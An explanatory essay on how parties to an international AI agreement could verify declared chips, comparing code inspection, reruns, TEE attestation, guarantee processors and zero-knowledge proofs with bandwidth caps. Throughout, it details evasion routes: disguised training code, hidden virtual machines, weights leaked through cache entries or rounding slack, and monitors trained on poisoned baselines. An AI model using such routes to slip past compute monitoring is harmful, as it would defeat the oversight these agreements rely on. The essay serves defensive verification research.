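Methods that check only declared chips miss undeclared ones, even if the verifier can see the code. But on declared chips, a verifier who examines the program can answer questions that a bound on bandwidth or leakage doesn't, such as which model is running and what people use it for. Five main methods do this, and they require trust in different things.

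| Method | What the verifier sees | What it can conclude | What it must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review and inspection | Source code, documents and staff | What the reviewed program does, if the inspectors understand it | That the facility runs this program and no other |
| Recomputation on the verifier's hardware | The program, weights and data for a sample of the work | That this program gives the recorded outputs | Its own machines, and the completeness of the traffic record |
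| Attestation | A signed statement from the prover's chip | Which software the chip loaded | The chip's design, its maker and the maker's secret keys |
| Guarantee processor | A verdict from a device attached to the chip | That the chip's work met the agreed rules | The device and the enclosure around it |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A mathematical proof | That a fixed but hidden program gives the recorded outputs | The mathematics, the software that encodes the program, and the traffic record |

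### Sending inspectors

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes an international team that would visit an AI developer to read its code, review its training records and interview key staff. The nearest precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites. Those inspectors deal mostly with physical materials, whereas AI inspectors would need to know enough about software and training to recognise a violation.

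A developer could evade the team by hiding code or moving the forbidden work to an organisation that hasn't registered as an AI developer. Interviews offer some protection because large projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But a state could restrict a violation to a small, vetted group, and projects may need fewer people as AI takes over more of the programming.

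The inspectors might also not understand the code they read. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, discusses this problem for military systems such as drones, whose software is long, secret and partly produced by machine learning. Mittelsteadt proposes opening only the parts relevant to the inspection. To check that a human decides when a drone fires, for example, inspectors would examine the weapons subsystem and trace where its instructions come from, without seeing the rest of the drone. This is harder to apply to a data centre, where any program that reaches the chips could train a model, so inspectors can safely skip little of the code.

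### Why seeing the program does not settle what it does

Suppose that the inspectors can read everything and have unlimited patience. Rice's theorem still rules out a perfect test of what arbitrary programs do. For a ban on training, the argument goes like this:

1. Suppose that a perfect checker exists. Given any program, it correctly answers whether the program ever outputs a newly trained model.
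2. Take any program Q, and write a new program that runs Q, throws away the result, then trains a small model and outputs it.
3. The new program outputs a model only if Q eventually finishes.
4. The checker's answer therefore reveals whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every program, so the perfect checker can't exist.

The theorem applies only to a checker that must be right about every possible program. Verification is still possible if the verifier refuses any program it doesn't understand, though it would then reject some legitimate programs.

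Deliberate disguise is a more practical problem. When Fable trained a neural network while making a chip's power consumption trace a reclining man, its program used a long sequence of small matrix multiplications, each computing one block of a real gradient, instead of calling a standard training library. A reviewer who searched the code for the usual training functions would have found none. Baker and colleagues list identifying obfuscated code, models and data among the field's unsolved problems. Reviewers also have to recognise unpublished training methods.

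### Agreeing in advance on what may run

The parties could restrict the programming language by accepting only programs written as computational graphs of limited depth. Such a graph is a fixed list of operations with no open-ended loops, so every program finishes and a checker can trace each number from input to output. The verifier would still have to recognise training steps, which can also be written as graphs, but the prover would have fewer ways to hide them.

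A simpler approach is to agree on a list of approved inference programs and model weights, as proposed in Plan A. The verifier then only has to check whether a program is on the list, without working out what it does. Like the frozen state used to show compartmentalization, the list works best during a pause on training, because someone has to judge each new model or faster program.

Mittelsteadt suggests that inspectors keep a hash, or cryptographic fingerprint, of the code they have reviewed. A device in the system could recalculate the hash from time to time and broadcast the result, which would show whether the code had changed since the inspection.

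Reading the source code doesn't prove what the chips are running, for two reasons. First, chips run a compiled version of the code, which may not match the source that inspectors read. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes reproducible builds as the ideal solution. They let anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools get an identical file and compare its hash with that of the file in use. This is not yet standard practice. Second, even if the file on disk is correct, the chips may be running something else. Recomputation and attestation are different ways of trying to verify what the chips run.

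### Rerunning the work where the verifier can see it

A leakage bound also relies on recomputation, but the verifier doesn't have to see the program. If the rerun happens on hardware the verifier trusts, the verifier can find out exactly which weights and software produced an output, and can then check rules unrelated to the number of bytes. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* gives as examples a ban on using approved models for fraud or covert influence campaigns, and a requirement that models reason in language people can read.

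Deciding whether an answer is fraudulent takes judgement, and millions of samples a day would be too many for human inspectors. The same paper suggests using AI inspectors that read the material and release only a verdict. In one existing protocol, the only possible answers are true, false, unsure and error. Because the prover keeps the records, the verifier can also recheck old ones with better software, so a cheater has to evade future tests as well as current ones.

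Checking training is harder than checking inference. The verifier would rerun random segments of a training run and compare the results, but Baker and colleagues warn that a prover might be able to construct a false record that passes this partial check without having done the full computation. They list detecting data and code designed for this purpose as another open problem.

The amount of computing looks manageable. The software has to give repeatable results, but this costs little. The AI company Thinking Machines reports an overhead of about 5%, DeepSeek describes its own as minimal, and both use such software in production training runs. Suppose that the verifier's machines have 1% of the facility's computing power and that each rerun costs ten times as much as the original, because the verifier uses a different type of chip:

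1% ÷ 10 = 0.1% of the work checked

A cheater could then expect to get away with about 1,000 false computations, which is tolerable if the parties also limit the size of each one. But the factor of ten is uncertain. One expert told Baker and colleagues that emulating an AI chip takes around 10,000 times as much computation as running it. At that rate, the same machines could check only one computation in a million.

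The main objection to this method is that it exposes secrets. The verifier's machine has to hold the prover's weights, inference software and customers' text. Physical isolation could slow leaks enough to protect the weights, but not a short secret such as the description of an algorithm. Some of this exposure is acceptable under Plan A, which would make much of this information open by default. Most states and companies would probably be less willing to accept it.

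*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* tries to solve the problem with a small auditing room inside the prover's data centre. The room would hold at least three separate computer clusters, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, none of them connected to any network. All of them would receive the same data, and a verdict could leave only if they agreed. The setup might fit in three racks, so guards could watch it much more closely than they could watch a data centre. The room would need to be very secure because, according to the paper, even a few leaked bits could be serious. A malicious machine could leak one bit by deliberately disagreeing with the others, so the parties would need to set a maximum number of faults.

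The verifier also needs fast chips for the reruns and may not trust any that it can buy. The paper proposes putting a small, simple computer in charge of an ordinary accelerator. This computer passes on the inputs but withholds the output that the prover claimed. Without that output, a compromised accelerator can't fake a match, so it has to do the calculation properly.

### Attestation by the prover's own chips

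The prover's chips could instead report what they are running. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor that keeps a program isolated and its memory encrypted, so that even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read or alter it. Gloria Z explains how it proves its state to someone elsewhere:

1. As the machine starts, the hardware takes a hash of each piece of software before running it.
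2. The verifier sends a fresh random number, so that the prover can't reuse an old answer.
3. The chip combines the hashes and the random number in a statement, and signs it with a key that traces back to one its manufacturer built in.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved software.

Attestation by trusted execution environments (TEEs) needs no rerun, and companies already have a commercial reason to build TEEs. Apple, Google and WhatsApp use them to assure customers that their private AI services can't reveal what customers type. The UK's AI Security Institute has run a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined that used TEEs for confidential safety tests. Baker and colleagues propose extending the method so that chips sign a certificate for every result, confirming which model produced an answer, or which code and data produced a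 model.

An attestation covers only what the hardware measured, and the measurements are easy to get wrong. If they leave out a configuration setting, the operator can use that setting to change how the approved program behaves. The security firm Trail of Bits emphasised this kind of gap in its audit of WhatsApp's design. An attacker might also compromise the operating system after the machine has started and the measurements have been taken.

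A more basic problem is that one processor can host several isolated programs. The operator could run the approved program in one virtual machine and forbidden training in another, and the first attestation would still be correct. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, where 1% of the computing is hidden:

100 chips × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ operations a second

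10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or just under four months

A draft treaty from MIRI uses 10²⁴ operations as its strict threshold. Attestation therefore needs network taps or resource accounting as much as a bound on bandwidth and leakage does.

TEEs also have a poor security record. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from them, for example by exploiting the shortcuts processors take to run faster, manipulating the voltage, or tapping the wires to the memory chips. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's TEEs, and individuals with small budgets have broken the protections of leading companies. Gloria Z reasonably points out that complex systems always have bugs, and that having many doesn't mean the approach is wrong. But the original designers were mainly worried about hostile software, while a state that owns the building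 can take the chips apart. Manufacturers usually can't repair flaws in the silicon, and replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Finally, anyone who controls the manufacturer's keys can sign a false statement that a chip ran the program, even if the chip doesn't exist. A Chinese verifier would have to trust that Nvidia, an American company, would never help an American data centre do this.

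### A guarantee processor next to each chip

The *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees* (FlexHEG) proposal would separate the device that checks the work from the chip that does it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two components. A guarantee processor monitors an AI chip and checks its work against agreed rules, such as a limit on the operations in a training run. A secure enclosure protects both the processor and the chip from tampering. In the more robust version, the guarantee processor sits in the path of the data, so its checks don't depend on the AI chip reporting its own activity accurately.

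The design would be open source so that each side could look for backdoors, and the developer wouldn't have to show its model to an auditor. The parties could also change the rules later if enough stakeholders they had named in advance approved the update.

To verify past work, the enclosure only needs to show signs of tampering that an inspector would notice. To provide a guarantee about the future, it has to disable the chip permanently when someone tries to break in. Otherwise a government could abandon the agreement, remove the guarantee processors and keep using the chips.

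Petrie and Aarne estimate that new hardware built into AI chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to become effective: one to four years to change the leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips no longer matter for frontier work. Attaching the device to existing chips, perhaps by replacing the network card, would be faster but would make it easier to disconnect. They wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks very unlikely. Ansari, in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), still classed on-chip metering of computation as needing research and development. Ansari also describes the guarantee processor as a single point of failure, and notes that nobody has published how much performance a chip loses when all its data passes through one.

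Both sides would also have to trust the same processor. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* advises against pursuing this. Researchers have built a hidden flaw into a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding circuits or changing the layout, which makes the flaw almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control specialists have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

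### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust anyone's chips. It lets the prover show that it knows a secret w for which:

C(x, w) = y

For inference, C is the model's design, w is its weights, x is the prompt and y is the answer. The verifier learns that the equation holds, and nothing about w beyond what x and y already reveal. The prover can replace the prompt and answer with commitments, so that the verifier sees neither. Most existing systems must reveal the model's design. The software that turns a model into equations must be correct, since mistakes in other uses of these proofs have let people prove false statements undetected.

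The usual objection is the cost. In one small test, with tiny models, proving that a token came from a committed model took over a million times as long as producing it. Sampling makes this more bearable. If the prover sets aside 0.1% of its computing for proofs, it can prove:

0.1% ÷ 1,000,000 = 1 token in a billion

A cheater could then send about a billion false tokens before the verifier caught one. At two bytes each, that is only two gigabytes.

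That figure turned out to be too low. Proving a token from scratch means proving the calculations for all the text before it, which for a 10,000-token conversation would raise the cost by another factor of about 10,000. To avoid this, the prover can commit to the KV cache and prove only the latest step. But each step also adds new entries to the cache, about 30 kilobytes in the case of Kimi K3. A false step could hide data in these entries, and later steps could pass it on while following the program correctly:

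30 kilobytes × 1 billion = 30 terabytes

The person who made the original calculation pointed out this error and still thought the result acceptable. That result is hard to accept if the aim is to protect weights, because 30 terabytes could hold about 30 copies of a trillion-weight model. Reducing the expected leak to one copy would take 3% of the facility's computing, and reducing it to a tenth of a copy would take 30%.

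Proofs take less computation if the prover uses whole numbers, which suit proof systems better than the rounded decimals AI chips use. In the same test, proving an integer version of the model was about ten times faster. However, the integer version sometimes produced a different token from the original, so the verifier had to allow some mismatches. These could hide about 0.3 bits of information per token. A busy pod that produces 720,000 tokens a second could leak 27 kilobytes a second this way, enough to send a terabyte in about 14 months. As with the tolerance for rounding, checking more tokens wouldn't reduce this leakage.

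A larger test suggests that a millionfold overhead is too pessimistic for integer proofs. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a forward pass by a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. The pass takes about 5.3 × 10¹³ operations, or 0.17 seconds at the chip's top speed, so the proof took nearly 5,000 times as long. It also covered all 2,048 tokens at once, which avoids the problem with the cache.

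*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* uses this result to estimate what daily checks could achieve in a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day. If every proof on a given day succeeds, the verifier can be 95% confident that the share of false answers was below the figure in the third column.

| GPUs used for proofs | Proofs a day | Largest false share | False answers a day at that share |
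|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 2.7% | 460 million |
| 10 | 1,100 | 0.28% | 48 million |
| 100 | 11,000 | 0.028% | 4.8 million |
| 1,000 | 108,000 | 0.0028% | 480,000 |

Even 1,000 GPUs would be only 0.5% of the fleet. By the paper's estimate, a proof for a model 100 times larger would take only ten times as much computation, but this extrapolates a trend from models of up to 13 billion weights to one with over a trillion.

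### Proving a training run

An agreement that allows some training would need proofs of a different kind. Baker and colleagues report an estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that this applies only to existing methods, and propose one that would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training:

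1. Before training, the developer commits to the data, the starting weights and a description of the training procedure.
2. During training, the chips publish hashes of selected intermediate results at every step, and network taps record hashes of the traffic between servers.
3. The auditor picks a step, and the developer reruns it from stored weights.
4. A special program checks that the rerun matches the published hashes and that a random sample of its arithmetic is correct. It then produces a proof that reveals neither the data nor the model.

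Step 4 saves most of the computing because the proof doesn't repeat the whole training step. It also checks the chip's actual rounded arithmetic, so it doesn't need an integer version of the model. The largest overhead comes from making training repeatable, which slowed training of a seven-billion-weight model by 1.6% to 8.2%. Storage would also be manageable, since keeping the weights from the latest 100 steps would take 81 terabytes for a model the size of Llama 3.1.

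The 2% to 10% figure leaves out the overhead of producing the proofs, so comparing it with the factor of 500,000 is somewhat misleading. The system is still a design, with 13 open problems and an estimated 36 months of work before a usable prototype. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues began with the simplest case, pretraining a model that uses all its weights for every token. Their design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres, and many frontier developers now rely on at least one of these.

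## The two approaches compared, assumption by assumption

Whether a verifier should limit a facility's traffic or examine its code depends largely on the rule being checked. Suppose one of the two rival states runs a data centre with 1,000 inference racks of 72 chips each, and the other wants to check it. The racks serve a model whose trillion weights take up one terabyte. A fully loaded rack sends 1.4 megabytes of answers a second, and the agreement caps each rack's traffic at 10 megabytes a second in each direction. The owner has promised to do no frontier training, run only approved models, safety-test each model before release, and keep the weights inside the building.

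| Rule | Bandwidth cap | Leakage bound | Compartmentalization | Code-based methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No frontier training | Slows it, by an amount that depends on the best training method | Slows it far more, if the declared work is inference | Rules out pretraining, if new weights need approval | Identify the declared program, and can allow training up to a limit |
| Only approved models | Establishes nothing | Ties sampled answers to a registered model | Ties sampled answers to a registered model | Identify the model, and can check what people use it for |
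| Safety test was run | Establishes nothing | Can date the test and tie it to a model | Can date the test and tie it to a model | Can also check the questions and the result |
| Weights stay inside | Gives little protection in a busy facility | Gives strong protection if reruns match exactly | Gives little protection unless the parties approve the program | Can find a program that copies the weights, but not a stolen disk |

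### Four rules in one building

A training run with as many operations as Lucid Computing's reference run would take 1,000 unrestricted racks about 40 days. Under the bandwidth cap, ordinary training would take tens of thousands of times as long. If the racks exchanged compressed data infrequently, as in Covenant-72B's training, the run would take an estimated 13 months, roughly ten times as long as without the cap, provided the method works with 1,000 copies of the model. A government might well be willing to wait that long.

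A leakage bound of 0.5% at each rack's edge makes the training run impractical only if the declared work is inference, in which case each exchange of updates would take about 44 days. Compartmentalization covers the case where the prover declares the training itself. A verifier who reruns the code can identify the program directly.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* lists the rule on approved models separately from the claim that chips are doing only inference. Unlike a cap, a leakage bound can distinguish one model's inference from another's, provided that the parties register a fingerprint of every approved model and the prover's sampled answers have to match one of them. A tolerance of 0.5% still allows one hidden token for every 200 declared ones. Across 1,000 busy racks, that is 3.6 million hidden tokens a second, so an unapproved model could do a great deal of secret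 work if the chips had time to run it.

Zero-knowledge proofs could also tie each answer to a model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests uses for them that include consumer products and checking compliance with agreements to slow AI development. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, attestation isn't ready for this facility because the secure modes of current chips generally don't suit models that need several terabytes of memory.

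A byte count is useless for the safety test. A leakage bound or compartmentalization produces a dated record, which could show that certain questions went in before the release date and that the registered model produced the answers, but someone still has to judge whether the questions were good. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test in a trusted execution environment that accepts only code both sides have approved, then checking that the same model is deployed. They warn that today's chips may not withstand an attack by a state, and that the science of testing models is at an early stage.

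Capping each rack's bandwidth does little to enforce the rule on weights in a large facility. One rack would need 28 hours to send a terabyte at its limit, but a thousand racks could each send a different thousandth of the file and finish in 100 seconds. A tighter cap on the building's outer link wouldn't help much, since the honest answers alone come to 1.4 gigabytes a second, and a file disguised as answers could leave in 12 minutes. A leakage bound of 0.5% would extend this to about 39 hours. Exact reruns are much more effective. If the verifier reruns one answer in a million, or about 100,000 a day, a cheater can expect to get only 1.2 gigabytes out before being caught.

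Compartmentalization has a loophole here that it doesn't have for training. A program could return any requested piece of its own weights, and its outputs would still match exactly on replay. Half a million such outputs of two megabytes each would contain the whole weights file. To close the loophole, the parties have to approve the program as well as keep it fixed, which requires some of the code review they wanted to avoid. A leakage bound has the same weakness if the prover may choose any program to explain its outputs.

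### What each method takes for granted

| Assumption about | Bandwidth cap | Leakage bound | Compartmentalization | Code-based methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | No method trains well within the cap | No method trains well on the small amount of hidden traffic | No method splits training into small tasks that start from fixed weights | Reviewers recognise new training methods, or the parties allow only listed programs |
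| Complete measurement | Every link at a pod's edge has a limiter | Taps record every message | Taps record every message, and a fair rule pairs inputs with outputs | Reruns need every message; attestation has to cover every chip |
| Hardware | The limiter works | Taps are faithful, and both sides accept the rerun machine | Taps are faithful, and the replay machine is empty and no faster than declared | Attestation relies on the prover's chips, reruns on the verifier's machines |
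| Cryptography | None | Commitments and jointly chosen random numbers are sound | Commitments are sound | Attestation needs signatures, and reruns need commitments |
| Repeatable computation | Not needed | Needed within a measured tolerance | Needed exactly | Needed for reruns, not for attestation |
| Secrecy | Traffic volumes reveal little | Nothing leaks from the rerun machine | Sizes, times and fingerprints reveal little | Inspectors and audit machines keep what they see secret |
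| Undeclared sites | Other means find them | Other means find them | Other means find them | Other means find them |

The last row is the same for every method. Lifland argues that even rules about safeguards need an inventory of chips, because a company could switch the safeguards off on hardware that nobody monitors.

A cap is weakest against new algorithms. If the parties instead allow only listed programs and the verifier reruns a sample of the work, a new algorithm doesn't help a cheater on the monitored chips, because it isn't on the list.

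The comparison reverses for cryptography, where the throttle has the advantage. It would hold even if every method of encryption and signature failed, whereas commitments would not. A prover who could construct two records with the same fingerprint could send the forbidden one and show the auditor the permitted one. Someone who could forge signatures could attest to software that no chip had loaded.

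This risk became less theoretical on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms in their joint statement, so a negotiator can't use it to tell whether a particular design for a tap or an attested chip is safe. The companies say that the flaws are mathematical, that they pose no immediate threat to the public, and that the newer American "post-quantum" standards are unaffected. Those standards mainly replace methods for signing messages and agreeing on keys. Attestation may therefore be more exposed than commitments, which rely on hash functions, but the companies haven't confirmed this.

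New verification equipment could use the post-quantum standards from the start, but some existing chips might be unable to switch from their built-in keys to a different kind of signature.

Whether a method needs repeatable computation mainly affects its cost and delay. A cap doesn't need it, so developers avoid the redesign that Lucid Computing warns about, and the parties don't have to build rerun machines or agree on who may enter the room that holds them.

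On hardware, Lucid suggests that two governments that don't trust each other's limiters could each install their own on the same cable, one after the other. The link could then run no faster than the stricter limiter allows, so the verifier would need only its own limiter to work. Attestation has no equivalent, because the chip that runs the work must also report on itself.

Secrecy is the only assumption whose failure mainly hurts the prover. If the rerun machine leaks, it exposes the prover's weights or its customers' text, though the verifier's conclusion may still be correct. A failure of any other assumption may lead the verifier to believe something untrue. The two sides may therefore rank the same methods differently. *If you can’t trust then verify* tries to limit the prover's exposure by letting the auditing computer see only a small fraction of the traffic and release only a signed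 verdict.

### How each one fails

A cap fails without warning when somebody finds a better training algorithm. The prover stays under the limit and the readings look normal, so the verifier may learn of the problem only when a new model appears. If researchers publish the method, the verifier can recalculate the slowdown and ask for a tighter cap. A missed cable also gives no warning, but an inspector may find it later because it is a physical object.

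A forged report can be much harder to discover because a good forgery looks exactly like an honest report. One stolen key is enough to produce any number of forgeries. Code checks can also fail without any forgery. If a hidden site used the racks' answers for reinforcement learning, the program, the weights and the outputs would all match the record. To find the violation, a reviewer would have to infer the purpose of the work from what people asked the model to do.

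The two approaches also give the verifier different chances of correcting a failure later. Committed records can be challenged for as long as the prover has to store them, whereas an old byte count shows only the volume of traffic. Under either approach, a cheater can prepare in private. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper by Cankaya, points out that an attacker can build a replica of the verification equipment and practise on it until an attack works reliably. Someone trying to defeat a cap could likewise practise low-communication training on a few undeclared chips.

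An unrecorded cable would defeat a cap, a leakage bound, compartmentalization and sampled reruns all at once. Stacking these methods therefore adds less assurance than it seems to. Suppose that two checks each have a 20% chance of missing a violation. If the misses are independent, both fail together 4% of the time:

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

Now suppose that there is a 10% chance of a hidden cable that defeats both. To miss 20% of violations overall, each check must then miss about 11% of those that don't use the cable, and the chance that both fail is:

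0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11 × 0.11 ≈ 0.11

The pair is nearly three times as likely to fail as the simple multiplication suggests. A second check on the same traffic helps less than one that doesn't rely on the cables, such as a power meter or an employee willing to report a violation.

### Which approach to prefer

Researchers disagree about which assumptions to rely on, largely because they have different rules in mind. Scher and Thiergart find interconnect limits especially promising for showing that known chips are not part of a large training run, though they think this goal is difficult overall. Whatever mix of methods a data centre uses, its owner must eventually argue that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation, an argument the two call non-trivial. They also expect that a cheater could spread a run over many sites of about 5,000 chips, so the verifier may have to monitor fairly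 small data centres too.

Cankaya starts from a longer list of rules, which includes approving models before anyone uses them, even inside a company, and banning certain uses of approved models. Coarse totals are weak evidence of compliance with such rules, so Cankaya wants evidence that can identify each piece of work. The hardest case on the list is an approved model doing forbidden work, and a system that could detect this could also detect an unapproved model or a secret training run. The same evidence would let the parties change the rules later without installing new hardware.

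Cankaya's argument is convincing for the four promises in the imagined facility, because a cap helps substantially with only one of them. The argument is weaker for a short agreement that bans only frontier training, because the parties would have to wait for equipment that checks things the agreement doesn't cover. Cankaya allows for this objection in the draft, asking readers whether identifying every piece of work is too ambitious and how large a secret project would have to be to matter.

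Lucid Computing takes a position between these two, proposing a cap first and recomputation later. It accepts that recomputation can give stronger guarantees if it works properly. Recomputation would also cover what the cap leaves out, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning inside a pod, and models small enough to train in one. Much of the early work would carry over, because a recomputation system would also need the cameras, the inspected cables and the division into pods.

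Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, to avoid depending on any single method: security features in the chips, network taps, analogue sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each could in principle verify compliance by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. They expect that a cheater could get around the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems, while the layers that rely on people could offer some assurance with little preparation. A plain bandwidth cap isn't one of the six. It would use the same cables as the network taps, so it would add less independence than a good whistleblower programme.

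Some writers think it is a mistake to try to avoid reading code. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. On this view, privacy-preserving tools would help, but a slowdown needn't wait for them. The proposal avoids most of the technical assumptions in the table but depends almost entirely on its assumptions about secrecy. States that would accept such access have a simpler problem than the one bounds are meant to solve.

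Auditing company records is a less intrusive form of access. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have each company log all its computing in chip-hours and label each job's purpose, with auditors checking the logs. In their example, research on new capabilities takes 66% of a company's computing without an agreement and 20% under one. They concede that basic logs couldn't support a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat, but argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6%.

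A cap can't slow software research much, so a verifier who wants to limit it needs some account of what the chips are used for, which logs of this kind provide. Lifland warns that if an agreement delays training runs but lets research continue, unused software improvements will pile up, and progress may come in a sudden burst when somebody approves the next run. Rivals might also steal the improvements in the meantime.

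Lui, writing in December 2026, warns against putting most of the field's technical and political effort into inference-only checks, which have become popular among verification researchers. If the parties later want to allow some training under a ceiling, proof that the chips do only inference won't help them. The warning applies to sampled reruns and zero-knowledge proofs of inference as much as to bandwidth caps. Lui doesn't call this work useless or suggest that everyone switch to verifying training.

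### Combining methods

The strengths of the two methods don't simply multiply. If audited logs leave 6% of the computing unexplained in the facility with 1,000 racks, that equals 60 racks, on which the reference run would take about 22 months. If the cheater set aside 60 whole racks, a tenfold slowdown from the cap would extend this to 18 years.

A sensible cheater would use 6% of every rack instead. Each round of training has five minutes of computing, which would now take 83 minutes, and the 46 minutes of sending would then add only about half as much again:

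22 months × (83 + 46) / 83 ≈ 34 months

The cap loses most of its effect because slow chips need less bandwidth. But to spread the work out, every rack would have to hold about eight terabytes of training data in memory the whole time, at eight bytes per weight. A memory check could expose this even if the chips spent 94% of the day on declared work. So a verifier who already has a cap and good logs would gain more from checking memory than from improving the logs slightly.

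Other combinations use one method to establish an assumption that another needs. For example, proofs or attestations can identify the model behind each declared answer, and network taps can show that no other answers left the facility. A bound can also serve as the routine check, with code access held in reserve. The racks run under the cap, and if an alarm goes off, the prover must reveal more in agreed steps. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself, and that inspectors under nuclear agreements already presume a violation in such cases.

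A cap also limits the damage while a stronger method is unavailable. If a software fault stopped all reruns for a month, a cap that slowed training tenfold would hold a cheater to three days' worth of training. The cap would do almost nothing to protect the weights during that month.

### Seeing the code once to set a limit

A verifier who can't have permanent access to the code may still get it for a few days. Scher and Thiergart point out that temporary access would provide correctly labelled examples from the actual machines, which would make it easier to recognise training from outside signs such as power use. The same visit could set a traffic limit:

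1. The prover lets inspectors confirm which programs the chips are running.
2. The chips do a normal range of permitted work, and then some known training, while the verifier's instruments record the traffic and the power.
3. The verifier sets a limit above what the permitted work needed and well below what the training needed.
4. The inspectors leave, and the instruments stay.

An experiment with electric current shows why the first step matters. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson used a coil to record 23.4 hours of the current that a GPU drew while idle, training a model and running inference. Kimpson built a monitor by fitting a statistical model to only the idle and inference recordings, without any examples of cheating. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. It also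 caught all 188 short bursts of training that alternated with declared inference, typically within three seconds.

The result depends on what the recordings contain. When Kimpson left out the idle periods, the monitor raised an alarm during 99.97% of honest idle time, which made the mistake obvious. If the operator secretly trained during the recording, however, the monitor could learn to accept training and miss it later, with no false alarms to reveal the problem. Only someone who could see what the chips were running would be likely to notice. A prover could similarly inflate a traffic limit by padding its answers with useless data during the visit. If this doubled the measured peak, the verifier would set the cap twice as high and get half the slowdown.

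False alarms would also be a problem at full scale. Kimpson's monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 72,000 chips with a sensor each would set off about 8,000 an hour. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but it suggests that sensors would be better for choosing which records the verifier should rerun than for proving a violation. The parties would also have to repeat the visit whenever new chips or models changed what normal work looked like.

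### What to install first

The simplest measures can come first because they require the fewest assumptions about new technology. Inspectors could enter a facility as soon as both governments agreed, and operators could then slow the links between racks in the ways that *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests.

Cankaya's working paper separates capturing the evidence from judging it, so the taps could start committing traffic well before anyone has built a trustworthy rerun machine or finished the audit room. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their tap to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

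The early records would be large but manageable if the operator could regenerate the formatting around each token and store only the tokens:

1,000 racks × 1.44 megabytes × 86,400 seconds ≈ 124 terabytes a day

Prompts, which are often longer than the answers, would add to this. The parties would need to decide early how long the prover must keep everything, because a violation cannot be proved once the record is gone.

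The parties would add recomputation once the rerun machines were ready, and could then relax the cap for work they had learned to check in other ways. Plan A puts the verification of training after that. Research needn't follow the same order, however. Proofs for training runs are still years from a usable prototype. If their development began only after inference-only checks were in place, the parties might have to choose between extending a complete pause and allowing training that nobody could verify.
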